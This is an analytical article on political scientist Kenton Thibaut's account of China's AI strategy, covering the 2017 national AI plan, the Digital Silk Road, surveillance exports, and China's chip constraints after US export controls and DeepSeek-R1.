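# Kenton Thibaut on China's National AI Strategy and Its Technology Ambitions

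## Thibaut's work, the 2017 AI plan and the party's aims

Kenton Thibaut is a political scientist who studies Chinese technology policy at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. She is senior resident fellow for China at its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which works on disinformation and digital policy, and a senior fellow at its Indo-Pacific Security Initiative. According to her DFRLab profile, she previously spent five years advising multinational firms on Chinese government relations and regulatory risk, and researched Chinese elite politics at the Brookings Institution. Her doctorate, from Georgetown University, examined the social and political reasons why rules on moving data across borders vary so much from place to place. She discusses Chinese AI in five texts: *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022), part of a three-year DFRLab project on Chinese influence; a 2023 sequel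 on how Beijing puts its strategy into practice; a January 2025 article on the AI company DeepSeek; a July 2025 comment on the American and Chinese action plans for AI; and *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), on Chinese technology in developing countries.

Most descriptions of Beijing's ambitions start with the national AI plan of 2017. Thibaut treats it as one piece of evidence in a wider argument about who sets the rules of the international order. None of these works is a full study of the plan.

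### The 2017 plan and its results

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on July 20, 2017. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI. The plan also claimed a world lead in voice and image recognition, but admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. To close the gap, it set out three steps, each with a target for the size of the industry. The "core" industry is AI itself, and "related" industries are those that AI is meant to help grow.

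| Target year | Level to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

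The State Council called for research in eight areas of basic theory, from machine learning to brain-inspired and quantum computing, along with new university departments and special channels for recruiting foreign scientists. It listed robots, self-driving vehicles, virtual reality and smart devices as new industries to build up, and manufacturing, farming, logistics and finance as existing ones to convert. Companies were to choose the technical approaches and lead on commercial products, while government planned, funded and regulated.

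Much of the plan covers public services and security, which overlap. AI was to help teachers, doctors and carers for the elderly, and to assist courts with evidence and case analysis. It would also help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which the drafters considered essential to social stability. They wanted the police to have video analysis, biometric identification and early-warning systems. They also wanted the armed forces to use AI in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, and civilian and military laboratories to share research with each other.

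The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge of carrying out the plan. A July 2025 study of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, places the plan within the industrial policy of its time, when leaders were looking for new sources of growth and had just seen state support succeed with 5G networks. They thought of AI mainly as separate applications, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. Policymakers did not yet see the potential of generative models, so the plan is a poor guide to what Beijing would later want from chatbots and AI agents.

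China is far ahead of the plan's targets for industry size. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, valued the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and a fifth above the target for 2030. A research institute under the same ministry put growth in 2025 at 40 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). If so, the industry was already worth around 860 billion yuan in 2024, more than double the State Council's target for 2025.

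These numbers warrant some caution because the ministry that publishes them also promotes the industry. Neither announcement defines "core" or gives a figure for related industries, for which the plan set its largest targets. The starting point is also uncertain. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) quoted an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017. Reaching 1.2 trillion from that base would take average growth of more than 70 percent a year for eight years. The industry has grown rapidly, but a wider definition of what counts as AI probably accounts for some of the rise.

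The plan's other goals are harder to assess. The State Council wanted AI to be widely used in manufacturing by 2025, and Li reported that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted it by the end of that year. The council also wanted an initial body of AI law. Regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between 2022 and 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment study notes that the government put off a comprehensive AI law. The weaknesses of 2017 have persisted, however. When a ministry official, Wei Wei, repeated the 1.2 trillion figure in December 2026, he still named high-end chips and underlying algorithms as areas that needed breakthroughs, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

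### The link to the Belt and Road

Thibaut focuses instead on the part of the plan that deals with other countries. The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad, and President Xi Jinping's signature foreign policy. Its digital arm, the Digital Silk Road, covers networks, data centres, cloud services and AI. Thibaut traces the idea for the Digital Silk Road to a 2015 paper from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and finds that Beijing was promoting it as a separate programme by 2019. The commission formally oversees the Belt and Road, but the Digital Silk Road is more loosely structured, and a few large technology firms start and run most of its projects.

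Thibaut gives the 2017 plan one sentence in this history. She writes that it "explicitly links" AI development to both the Belt and Road and the Digital Silk Road, through international cooperation bases, joint research centres and the promotion of international AI standards. She is right about the Belt and Road. The State Council wanted such bases and centres built with the initiative's support, and wanted AI applications to spread faster in the countries along the route. It also encouraged Chinese companies to buy firms and open laboratories overseas, and to help write international standards or lead the work. The English translation does not name the Digital Silk Road, so Thibaut is inferring that link. The inference is reasonable because the Digital Silk Road later came to include AI projects in Belt and Road countries.

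The plan's Belt and Road passage is a few lines long and sits in a chapter on resources. Most of the document concerns laboratories, factories, schools, courts and police inside China. A reader who knew the plan only from Thibaut's sentence would think it more outward-looking than it is.

Thibaut cites the 2017 AI plan to show that a recent change in the Digital Silk Road fits national AI strategy. In her account, Beijing has since 2023 put less stress on cables and telecom equipment and more on what Xi calls "soft connectivity", which covers services, technology diplomacy and AI governance. The lines she cites show that the idea was present six years before that change, but they don't explain why the leadership wants influence over other countries' digital rules. Thibaut explains that with a separate argument.

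### Discourse power and the party's motives

Thibaut made the argument in 2022, drawing mostly on Chinese academic articles, party documents and speeches. It starts from the view, found in the Chinese scholarship she surveys, that the United States dominates partly because it decided what counts as normal. The American idea of human rights, centred on individual liberty, became widely known as "universal values". The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which the United States did much to shape, often tied their funding to open markets and democratic reform. China joined this system as a "rule taker".

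For thirty years after 1978, China's leaders tolerated this. They wanted growth and stability, and followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide their strength and bide their time. Thibaut dates the change to 2008. China's economy grew by 8.7 percent in 2009 and 10.4 percent in 2010 while Western countries were still struggling with the financial crisis, and young nationalists online were demanding a tougher foreign policy. Beijing also began to apply the phrase "core interests", once limited largely to territory and party rule, to many other issues. Thibaut cites a count by the China scholar Michael Swaine, who found the phrase in one *People's Daily* article on foreign policy in 2001 and in 325 in 2010.

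As the party grew more confident, it also felt more threatened. A one-party state can never be fully legitimate in an international order that has liberal democracy built into it. Thibaut's best evidence that the party saw a threat is Document No. 9, an internal party paper from April 2013 that later leaked, in which the leadership described belief in universal values as a danger to the party. She also describes the "three afflictions", a scheme some Chinese academics use that groups foreign criticism, such as a hostile report on human rights, with invasion and famine. In this scheme, Mao Zedong ended foreign aggression against China, Deng ended its hunger, and Xi's task is to end its suffering from foreign criticism.

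The last step in Thibaut's argument concerns technology. Chinese officials and scholars see the current wave of digital invention as a rare moment when the ranking of powers can change. Thibaut quotes one official, Chen Wenhui, who wrote in 2020 that the digital economy was forcing a reshuffle and offered China a "first-mover advantage". The English translation of the 2017 plan uses the same phrase in its opening paragraph, and this is where the plan supports her argument most directly. The earlier steps, about norms and legitimacy, rest on other documents.

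On this account, China lacks discourse power (*huayuquan*), the ability to set the terms, norms and values of international debate and have others accept them. Following Chinese scholars, Thibaut divides it into two parts. The "power to speak" is the ability to put forward and spread a coherent vision of world order. The "power to be heard" is the ability to win over an audience, which ultimately means building one's values into the norms, rules and technical standards by which states deal with each other. For example, Chinese media and diplomats use the power to speak when they promote "cyber sovereignty", Beijing's term for a state's right to full control of the internet within its borders. China exercises the power to be heard when other governments adopt that position as their own, or when an international body writes rules that assume it.

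China gains support for its position on cyber sovereignty whether a government backs the idea to become independent of foreign technology companies or to censor its critics. Thibaut does not conclude that Beijing wants to turn other countries into dictatorships.

Thibaut's argument is weakest where she infers what leaders believe from what scholars write. She defends the inference by arguing that party bodies commission and use this research. She cites a 2022 paper on discourse power, written by a professor at the Central Party School and funded by a foundation that answers to the party's United Front Work Department. This shows official interest in the subject, but not that leaders share every view in the literature, which is itself divided. She also cites a survey of 108 Chinese articles in which only about 26 percent of the authors saw the United States as using its control of the international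 system to contain China. Document No. 9 is stronger evidence of the leadership's views because the party wrote it for its own members.

The Carnegie Endowment study offers a rival explanation, attributing Chinese AI policy largely to two domestic pressures, economic growth and ideological control. It argues that leaders loosen the rules and use AI to lift the economy when they feel behind in technology, as they did from 2017 and again after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They tighten ideological control when they feel strong, as in the crackdown on technology firms from 2020. This explanation fits the 2017 plan, with its industry targets and light regulation, better than an argument about world order does. It does less to explain why Beijing spends effort on AI diplomacy in Africa or at the United Nations, where Thibaut's argument is strongest.

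Thibaut's position has moved somewhat towards the economic view. In 2022 she wrote of a purposeful, "integrated strategy". By 2026 she was describing China's digital expansion as a convergence of priorities "rather than a single linear strategy". She also emphasized a commercial motive for that expansion, since Chinese high-tech firms produce more than the home market can absorb and security fears have narrowed their access to rich countries.

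### Later policy: AI+ and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 2017 plan remains formally in force until 2030, but newer documents now set the direction. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025) changed the measure of progress from the size of the AI industry to the use of AI beyond it. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 across six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

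The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, includes AI+ and adds a programme for computing power, algorithms and data. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. None of the 20 headline indicators in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, measures AI directly. The nearest is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which is to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent, a non-binding forecast. The tone is also more confident. The researcher Meicen Sun recalled in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier, Chinese science officials still talked of not falling too far behind the United States.

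The most relevant change for Thibaut's argument is in the sixth AI+ field, cooperation abroad. It took up a few lines in the 2017 plan and now has its own section, in which the State Council promises to help countries of the Global South build up their AI capabilities and backs the United Nations as the main channel for governing the technology. This section is much closer to the strategy she describes than anything in the 2017 plan.

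## How the state and companies work together, at home and in surveillance

Chinese companies, many of them private, develop and sell most of the technology that these plans call for. Thibaut reports that Beijing calls this arrangement "government guidance and enterprise leadership". On the Digital Silk Road, the government presents itself as the "top-level designer, promoter, and coordinator".

Beijing gives broad guidance. It wants other countries to adopt Chinese AI standards and Chinese firms to sell AI together with the ports, networks and data centres they build. It also pays to train engineers and officials abroad. Provinces and companies work out the details, and their interests often differ from Beijing's. Thibaut cites the political scientist Audrye Wong, who found that some provinces follow a central policy only in name, others carry out the parts that suit them, and some manage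 to change the policy itself.

### The party and state bodies in charge

In 2022, Thibaut placed more emphasis on the central leadership. She wrote that under Xi, the party practises "top-level design", in which its Central Committee sets priorities for every part of government. A 2018 reorganisation gave party bodies more control over state ministries. She also listed the organisations responsible for discourse power, some of which also shape digital policy.

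| Body | Role in Thibaut's account |
|---|---|
| Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Regulates online content and helps to write international rules and standards for digital technology |
| Central Propaganda Department | Sets the ideological line for news media, publishing and film |
| United Front Work Department | Builds networks of sympathetic foreigners |
| Foreign Affairs Commission | Sets diplomatic strategy |
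| International Liaison Department | Promotes Chinese policies to foreign political parties |
| State Council Information Office | Publicises Chinese ideas of governance abroad |
| People's Liberation Army | Promotes a good image of the army and party, and develops cyber and information warfare |

The cyberspace office has the clearest digital role. It is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Thibaut chose these bodies for their work on messages and norms, so the table leaves out agencies that handle industry and money, such as the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries of commerce and finance. Her full list includes companies, which the Central Propaganda Department calls "irreplaceable" in spreading Chinese ideas abroad and urges to be "proactive in publicity".

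### A directed programme or a label

Many analysts see the Digital Silk Road as a single programme, which is how it would look if the party tightly controlled all these actors. Hemmings (2020), for instance, treats it as part of a grand strategy to export Chinese companies, standards and methods of government. He warns that China could use data from "smart" ports to delay a particular country's or leader's containers, as a sanction it could deny.

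Cheng and Zeng (2023), in *"Digital Silk Road" as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy*, argue the opposite. They trace the idea to a contest between government agencies. In a 2015 paper, the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries of foreign affairs and commerce proposed an "Information Silk Road". It consisted mainly of optical cables, which gave work to state-owned carriers such as China Mobile but little to private internet firms. The Cyberspace Administration had almost no part in it. That July its director, Lu Wei, announced a "Digital Silk Road" in Brussels that covered cyberspace, his own agency's territory, and gave internet companies a leading role. The State Council still used the older version in a 2016 plan, but Xi adopted the new name in May 2017 and extended it to AI, quantum computing and smart cities.

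Companies then gave the phrase their own meanings. Alibaba, an e-commerce group, described the Digital Silk Road as a road for global free trade and presented its trading platform for small businesses as a contribution to the Belt and Road. Its founder, Jack Ma, said of the platform in 2017, "This is our own initiative." Tencent, which makes much of its money from games and entertainment, called digital culture the "new silk". The two companies were also competing for the same foreign customers. Alibaba had paid about $1 billion for control of Lazada, a Southeast Asian shopping site, and Tencent had invested in the owner of Lazada's main rival, Shopee. Cheng and Zeng conclude that company interests have dominated the Digital Silk Road.

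Thibaut accepts much of this. She calls the Digital Silk Road a "flexible framework" and reports that Tencent and Alibaba relabelled existing investments in Southeast Asia to win political support. She also cites a count of official documents showing that central bodies issued 21 plans related to the Digital Silk Road between 2015 and 2019. They then used the phrase much less, as the United States pressed its partners to avoid Chinese equipment, but provinces issued 42 documents in 2021 alone.

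The count shows who used the phrase and when, but it is weaker evidence about projects, partly because China has more than thirty provincial-level governments and only one central government. Some provincial plans also had little to do with foreign countries. Guangxi, a poorer province on the border with Vietnam, promoted an "Information Harbor" for trade with Southeast Asia largely to develop its own networks and industries, and was still looking for investors in 2021.

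Cheng and Zeng make a strong case that nobody designed the Digital Silk Road in advance. They are less convincing on how free the companies are. In 2020 the government stopped a $34.5 billion share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and it later fined both Alibaba and Tencent under the anti-monopoly law. Cheng and Zeng cite these events as signs of tension between state and business, but the events also show that the state can overrule its largest private companies. Alibaba and Tencent may not be typical, either, because they earn most of their money in China. Huawei and ZTE, which make telecom equipment, depend much more on foreign sales and on the state loans that often pay for them.

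Other scholars take a position between the two. In *Situating the Internet in China's Belt and Road Initiative*, Shen finds a growing alliance between the state and internet companies, whose aims include reducing excess industrial capacity and helping Chinese companies expand abroad. Robert Greene and Paul Triolo, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), describe the Digital Silk Road as a brand for almost any telecom or data business that Chinese firms did in Belt and Road countries. They find substantial state support for these projects, but much less coordination than Beijing projected or foreign observers feared.

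### Subsidies, loans and exports

Thibaut writes that at home, Huawei benefits from tens of billions of dollars in grants, cheap credit, tax incentives and other subsidies. The state also lends to Chinese companies' foreign customers, mainly through the Export-Import Bank of China and the China Development Bank, which are policy banks that lend in support of government aims. In one common arrangement, a policy bank lends to a foreign government or telecom operator, which spends the money on Chinese equipment and repays the loan over several years. This gets the supplier its money early and spares the buyer a large upfront payment.

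State finance also helps Chinese companies undercut their rivals. In Southeast Asia, they commonly list cloud services at 20 to 40 percent below American providers' prices. Thibaut gives other reasons for the gap. Companies can cover losses on cloud services with profits from other businesses, and price wars in China have pushed costs down. She does not estimate how much of the discount comes from the state, so the gap alone is not enough to conclude that subsidies are the main cause.

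Subsidies, price wars and excess capacity all encourage companies to sell abroad. Thibaut emphasizes the excess capacity, which she traces to government plans from the 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020) onwards. She notes that China's high-tech exports rose from about $360 billion in 2009 to $856 billion in 2024.

These export figures only weakly support her argument. They cover a World Bank category that also includes aircraft, medicines and scientific instruments, and they rose by about 6 percent a year without adjusting for inflation. China's economy more than tripled in dollar terms over the same period, so it grew faster than high-tech exports. Excess capacity may still explain why particular companies went abroad, but total exports cannot show whether it does.

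Estimates of how much China has spent on digital projects abroad vary even more. Thibaut collects several, including some from AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese development finance.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged Digital Silk Road investment | by 2018 | $200 billion |
| Completed Digital Silk Road projects | 2013–2019 | $17 billion |
| Digital Silk Road projects that China had committed to or financed (AidData) | by 2021 | over $74 billion |
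| Digital Silk Road commitments to Africa | 2021 | $8 billion |
| 155 projects that used or enabled AI, in 65 low- and middle-income countries (AidData and the think tank RAND) | 2000–2017 | $4.5 billion |

Thibaut warns that these figures can't be added together, because some cover money promised and others money spent, and they differ on whether to include private investment and on what makes a project "digital". She gives two figures even for a single bank's lending, putting the Export-Import Bank's Belt and Road loans at the end of 2022 at $341.6 billion in one passage and $309 billion in another.

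She still considers it reasonable to put China's total investment in Belt and Road digital projects in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but says this is an inference. It depends heavily on the $200 billion in pledges, since the estimate for completed projects is less than a tenth of that. The AI figure is the most specific of the five, at an average of about $29 million per project, but it stops in 2017 and so excludes generative AI.

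The loans can be both attractive and risky for a poorer country. Thibaut cites the US Government Accountability Office, which found that China provided $679 billion for infrastructure in five sectors between 2013 and 2021, while the United States provided $76 billion. Chinese policy banks also rarely demand political or economic reform in return. But about 85 percent of China's development finance is debt, and some contracts require the borrower to pay its income from commodity exports into offshore accounts, many of which the lenders control. AidData found that in low-income commodity exporters, the balances in these accounts average more than 20 percent of yearly payments on foreign public debt. This finding covers Chinese lending in general, not digital projects specifically.

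### Surveillance and data at home

The Chinese government is also a major customer for AI. Police forces have bought facial recognition on a large scale, as the 2017 plan intended, and cities have bought "city brain" systems to run traffic and other services. The best known, which Alibaba launched in Hangzhou in 2016, combines video from road cameras with other data to adjust traffic lights and detect accidents. During the pandemic, the authorities used "health codes" on people's phones to control movement. Cheng and Zeng note that such uses have hurt Chinese companies abroad, where critics see them as agents of "digital authoritarianism".

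Chinese law also helps the government obtain data that companies hold. In 2022, Thibaut wrote that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gives the state extensive power to request information from firms in China, and that Article 2 extends the law to Chinese companies abroad. The second claim appears to be wrong, because Article 2 applies the law to networks in mainland China. The National Intelligence Law, also from 2017, would support her point better, because it obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and does not limit that duty to Chinese territory.

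Thibaut also argued that the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people no protection against government access to their data. This is slightly too strong, because the law requires state agencies to stay within their legal powers when they handle personal data, although they can do so without informing people if notice would obstruct their work.

In her 2023 report, Thibaut argues that China gains access to foreign data by selling technology, setting standards and advising governments on digital rules, and that it can use the data to improve its censorship and propaganda. Her main example is Nebula, a Chinese company that collects and analyses foreign public opinion on news about China. In 2016 it signed a contract with CCTV+, a state video news agency. Thibaut writes that the state could use Nebula's data for something as harmless as a tourism campaign,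 or to help the army with psychological operations against Taiwan. The contract is good evidence that state media want such data, but she infers the military use from what the data makes possible.

The best evidence on whether surveillance also builds the AI industry comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They studied companies that sell facial recognition to the Chinese police. These companies need huge numbers of images to train their software, and police cameras can supply far more than most private firms could collect. If a company can reuse the data or the trained software in commercial products, a police contract gives it a kind of subsidy on top of the payment.

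To test this, the economists used a Ministry of Finance database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and linked the suppliers to records of new software. They compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with forces that had few, rather than comparing companies with and without contracts, because better companies may win more contracts and any contract brings in money. Both kinds of police contract bring in revenue, but a force with many cameras has much more video to share. Companies that worked for the forces with many cameras went on to develop significantly more commercial software.

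In *AI-tocracy* (2023), written with Andrew Kao, the same economists found that companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract than before. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests in their area, and companies with contracts became more likely to export.

The two papers are strong evidence that police demand helped the facial-recognition industry grow, and that data was part of the reason. The effect may be smaller elsewhere in AI. Faces look much the same on a police camera as at an office entrance, so the same software can serve both police and offices. Chatbots learn mostly from text, so police video is of little use to them. The economists measured how many products companies released, which is only a rough guide to the products' quality.

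### Safe City systems abroad

Huawei sells surveillance systems to foreign governments under the name "Safe City". Thibaut describes China's surveillance exports as AI-driven cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software. Huawei claims to have supplied over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions, including Brazil, Serbia, Singapore, Spain and South Africa. The figure does not separate cities that use facial recognition from those that bought simpler equipment. Newer deals often combine surveillance with other services. In November 2024, Huawei signed a memorandum with Bangladesh's government on smart transport, AI surveillance and cloud computing.

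Critics worry most about weak oversight. Thibaut quotes the scholar Bulelani Jili, who writes that African governments acquire and use these tools "without public consent or robust accountability measures". Without such safeguards, a system bought to catch thieves can also track journalists or opposition politicians. Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, examined a wide range of Chinese texts and concluded that the Digital Silk Road may facilitate digital authoritarianism. However, official texts are better evidence of what Beijing wants to promote than of how foreign police use the equipment.

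Thibaut argues that most governments in the Global South adopt AI for domestic purposes, such as better public services, more efficient administration and economic growth. Many are under pressure to show quick results, and local officials find it convenient that Chinese companies offer a complete system with financing. She thinks some of these governments support China at the United Nations more out of pragmatism than ideology.

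Some buyers do want more control over their citizens, and Beijing sells to them as readily as to anyone else. In 2023, Thibaut observed from anecdotal evidence that China's efforts to gain influence tended to go furthest in countries that already restricted civic freedoms and where a small political elite made the decisions. She was writing about influence in general, but if surveillance exports follow the same pattern, the harm they do will depend heavily on whether the buying country's courts, legislature and press can hold the police to account.

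## Chips, DeepSeek and technological self-reliance

Surveillance systems, cloud services and chatbots run on computer chips, and China still depends on foreign technology for the most advanced ones. The party wants to end this dependence, a goal it calls technological self-reliance.

Thibaut finds the aim of technological self-reliance in the 2015 planning paper to which she traces the Digital Silk Road. She says the paper called for a Belt and Road information technology system that was "much more indigenized" and less reliant on Western standards and technologies. Her footnote cites the National Development and Reform Commission's *Vision and Actions on Jointly Building Silk Road Economic Belt*, but the English text does not support her reading. *Vision and Actions* invites other countries to cooperate on information technology and promises to uphold free trade and an open world economy,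 but does not mention relying less on the West.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China had set out in 2014 to lead every major segment of the chip industry by 2030. Chan (2026) added that the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls.

### Why chips are the weak point

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once. Each chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers of the memory. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.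 China has companies at most of these stages, including Huawei in design, SMIC in manufacturing and CXMT in memory. All of them trail the leaders, and none can legally buy an EUV machine.

American export controls apply to chips and the tools for making them. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These rules covered physical shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad.

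In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the controls. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chip sales to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries also face extra licensing requirements.

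### DeepSeek-R1 and the phone chip of 2023

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Thibaut (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'* that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 model on several core tasks, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and that anyone could use it for free. The hardware impressed researchers most, because US export controls barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H100 and DeepSeek may have done most of the training on a weaker chip, the H800.

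Nvidia made the H800 for China after the 2022 controls, mainly by slowing the links between chips. A very large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave those chips idle while they wait for data. In Thibaut's account, DeepSeek compensated for the slow links by making better use of the bandwidth between chips, which also made training much cheaper.

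Some observers asked whether the export controls had failed. Thibaut thought it was too early to conclude that they had, because Chinese data centres were still running tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions. The history of the H800 supports her. Washington did not ban its sale to China until October 2023, so a model that DeepSeek trained on legally bought chips is weak evidence about the later ban. However, the old chips explain only how DeepSeek could train R1 at all. R1's training cost was low because of DeepSeek's engineering, which export controls do not affect.

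Thibaut compared R1 to an earlier shock, Huawei's 2023 release of a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, which the controls should have made impossible. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed circuits. She attributed the chip to ASML machines that Chinese firms had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect, rather than to Chinese innovation or illegal purchases.

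She is right that the phone chip depended on foreign machines, but it also took engineering skill. Without EUV, Chinese manufacturers have to print fine circuits in several passes on older deep ultraviolet machines, which Chan says severely reduces the share of working chips and raises their cost. SMIC has also kept expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that its capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Some of that growth may come from machines SMIC bought earlier and is still installing. Even so, the growth is hard to reconcile with a one-off stockpile that only gave China more time.

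The comparison works better for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading model of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Foreign parts therefore hid the effect of the controls for a time, as Thibaut suggested, though she had ruled out smuggling in the case of the phone.

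### The forecast and the evidence from late 2026

Thibaut also said that "China AI researchers" expected the controls to affect China's ability to develop frontier models "in a couple of years", when its data centres needed to upgrade. She added that the effect might instead appear once American companies had fully adopted Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips at the time. Two years from January 2025 is the start of 2027, so the evidence from late 2026 is a fair test of the forecast.

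The forecast on hardware has held up well. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how far China is behind in computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. One unit is the power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of a leading chip (quadrillion low-precision operations per second) | 2 (Huawei Ascend 950) | 13.5 (Nvidia B300) |
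| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) |
| Combined power of those chips (H100 equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Power of a very large data centre (H100 equivalents) | 81,000 (Huawei, Horinger) | about 1.1 million (SpaceX, Colossus 2) |

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei therefore produces about 25 times less computing power. Huawei accounted for roughly half of domestic AI chip sales in 2025, so doubling its figure to include China's other chipmakers would still leave the country's output below a tenth of Nvidia's.

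The data-centre figures are less certain. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips would fill them. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, in Tennessee. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger.

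Memory is now Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026, about when the researchers expected the controls to start having a real effect. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese models, however, have not fallen nearly as far behind. In April 2026, Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind the American frontier, and told Congress that Chinese developers had stayed close despite the restrictions. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information that DeepSeek's own researchers put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at three to six months. The gap was similar in January 2025, when R1 came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The forecast was about frontier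 models, so this is the strongest evidence against it.

Chinese developers kept up partly by needing less compute. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and store numbers less precisely to save memory. Developers also used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models.

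They also kept using American chips. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and this played a vital role in training its Kimi K3 model. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. That is more than Huawei's entire output for the year.

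The small gap between models is therefore poor evidence that China can do without American hardware. A better test is only now beginning, because the United States cracked down on smuggling in 2025, American developers began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, and the new rule on remote access followed in November. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible.

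Whether Chinese chips can make up the shortfall depends on the task. Running a finished model, known as inference, is less demanding than training one. Chinese chips already run some popular models, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an analysis by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are a version Huawei optimised for one stage of inference.

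The use of Chinese chips for training is harder to judge. Hugging Face reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, one of several such claims that Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But analysts said in September 2026 that training in China still often relied on American chips, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

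The controls have also pushed China towards the self-reliance they were meant to hinder. Chan thinks they slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry later, because they led Beijing to rebuild almost the whole supply chain at home. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, makes the same point. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ren asked the *New York Times* to pass on his thanks to Trump and predicted that China would overtake the United States in chips.

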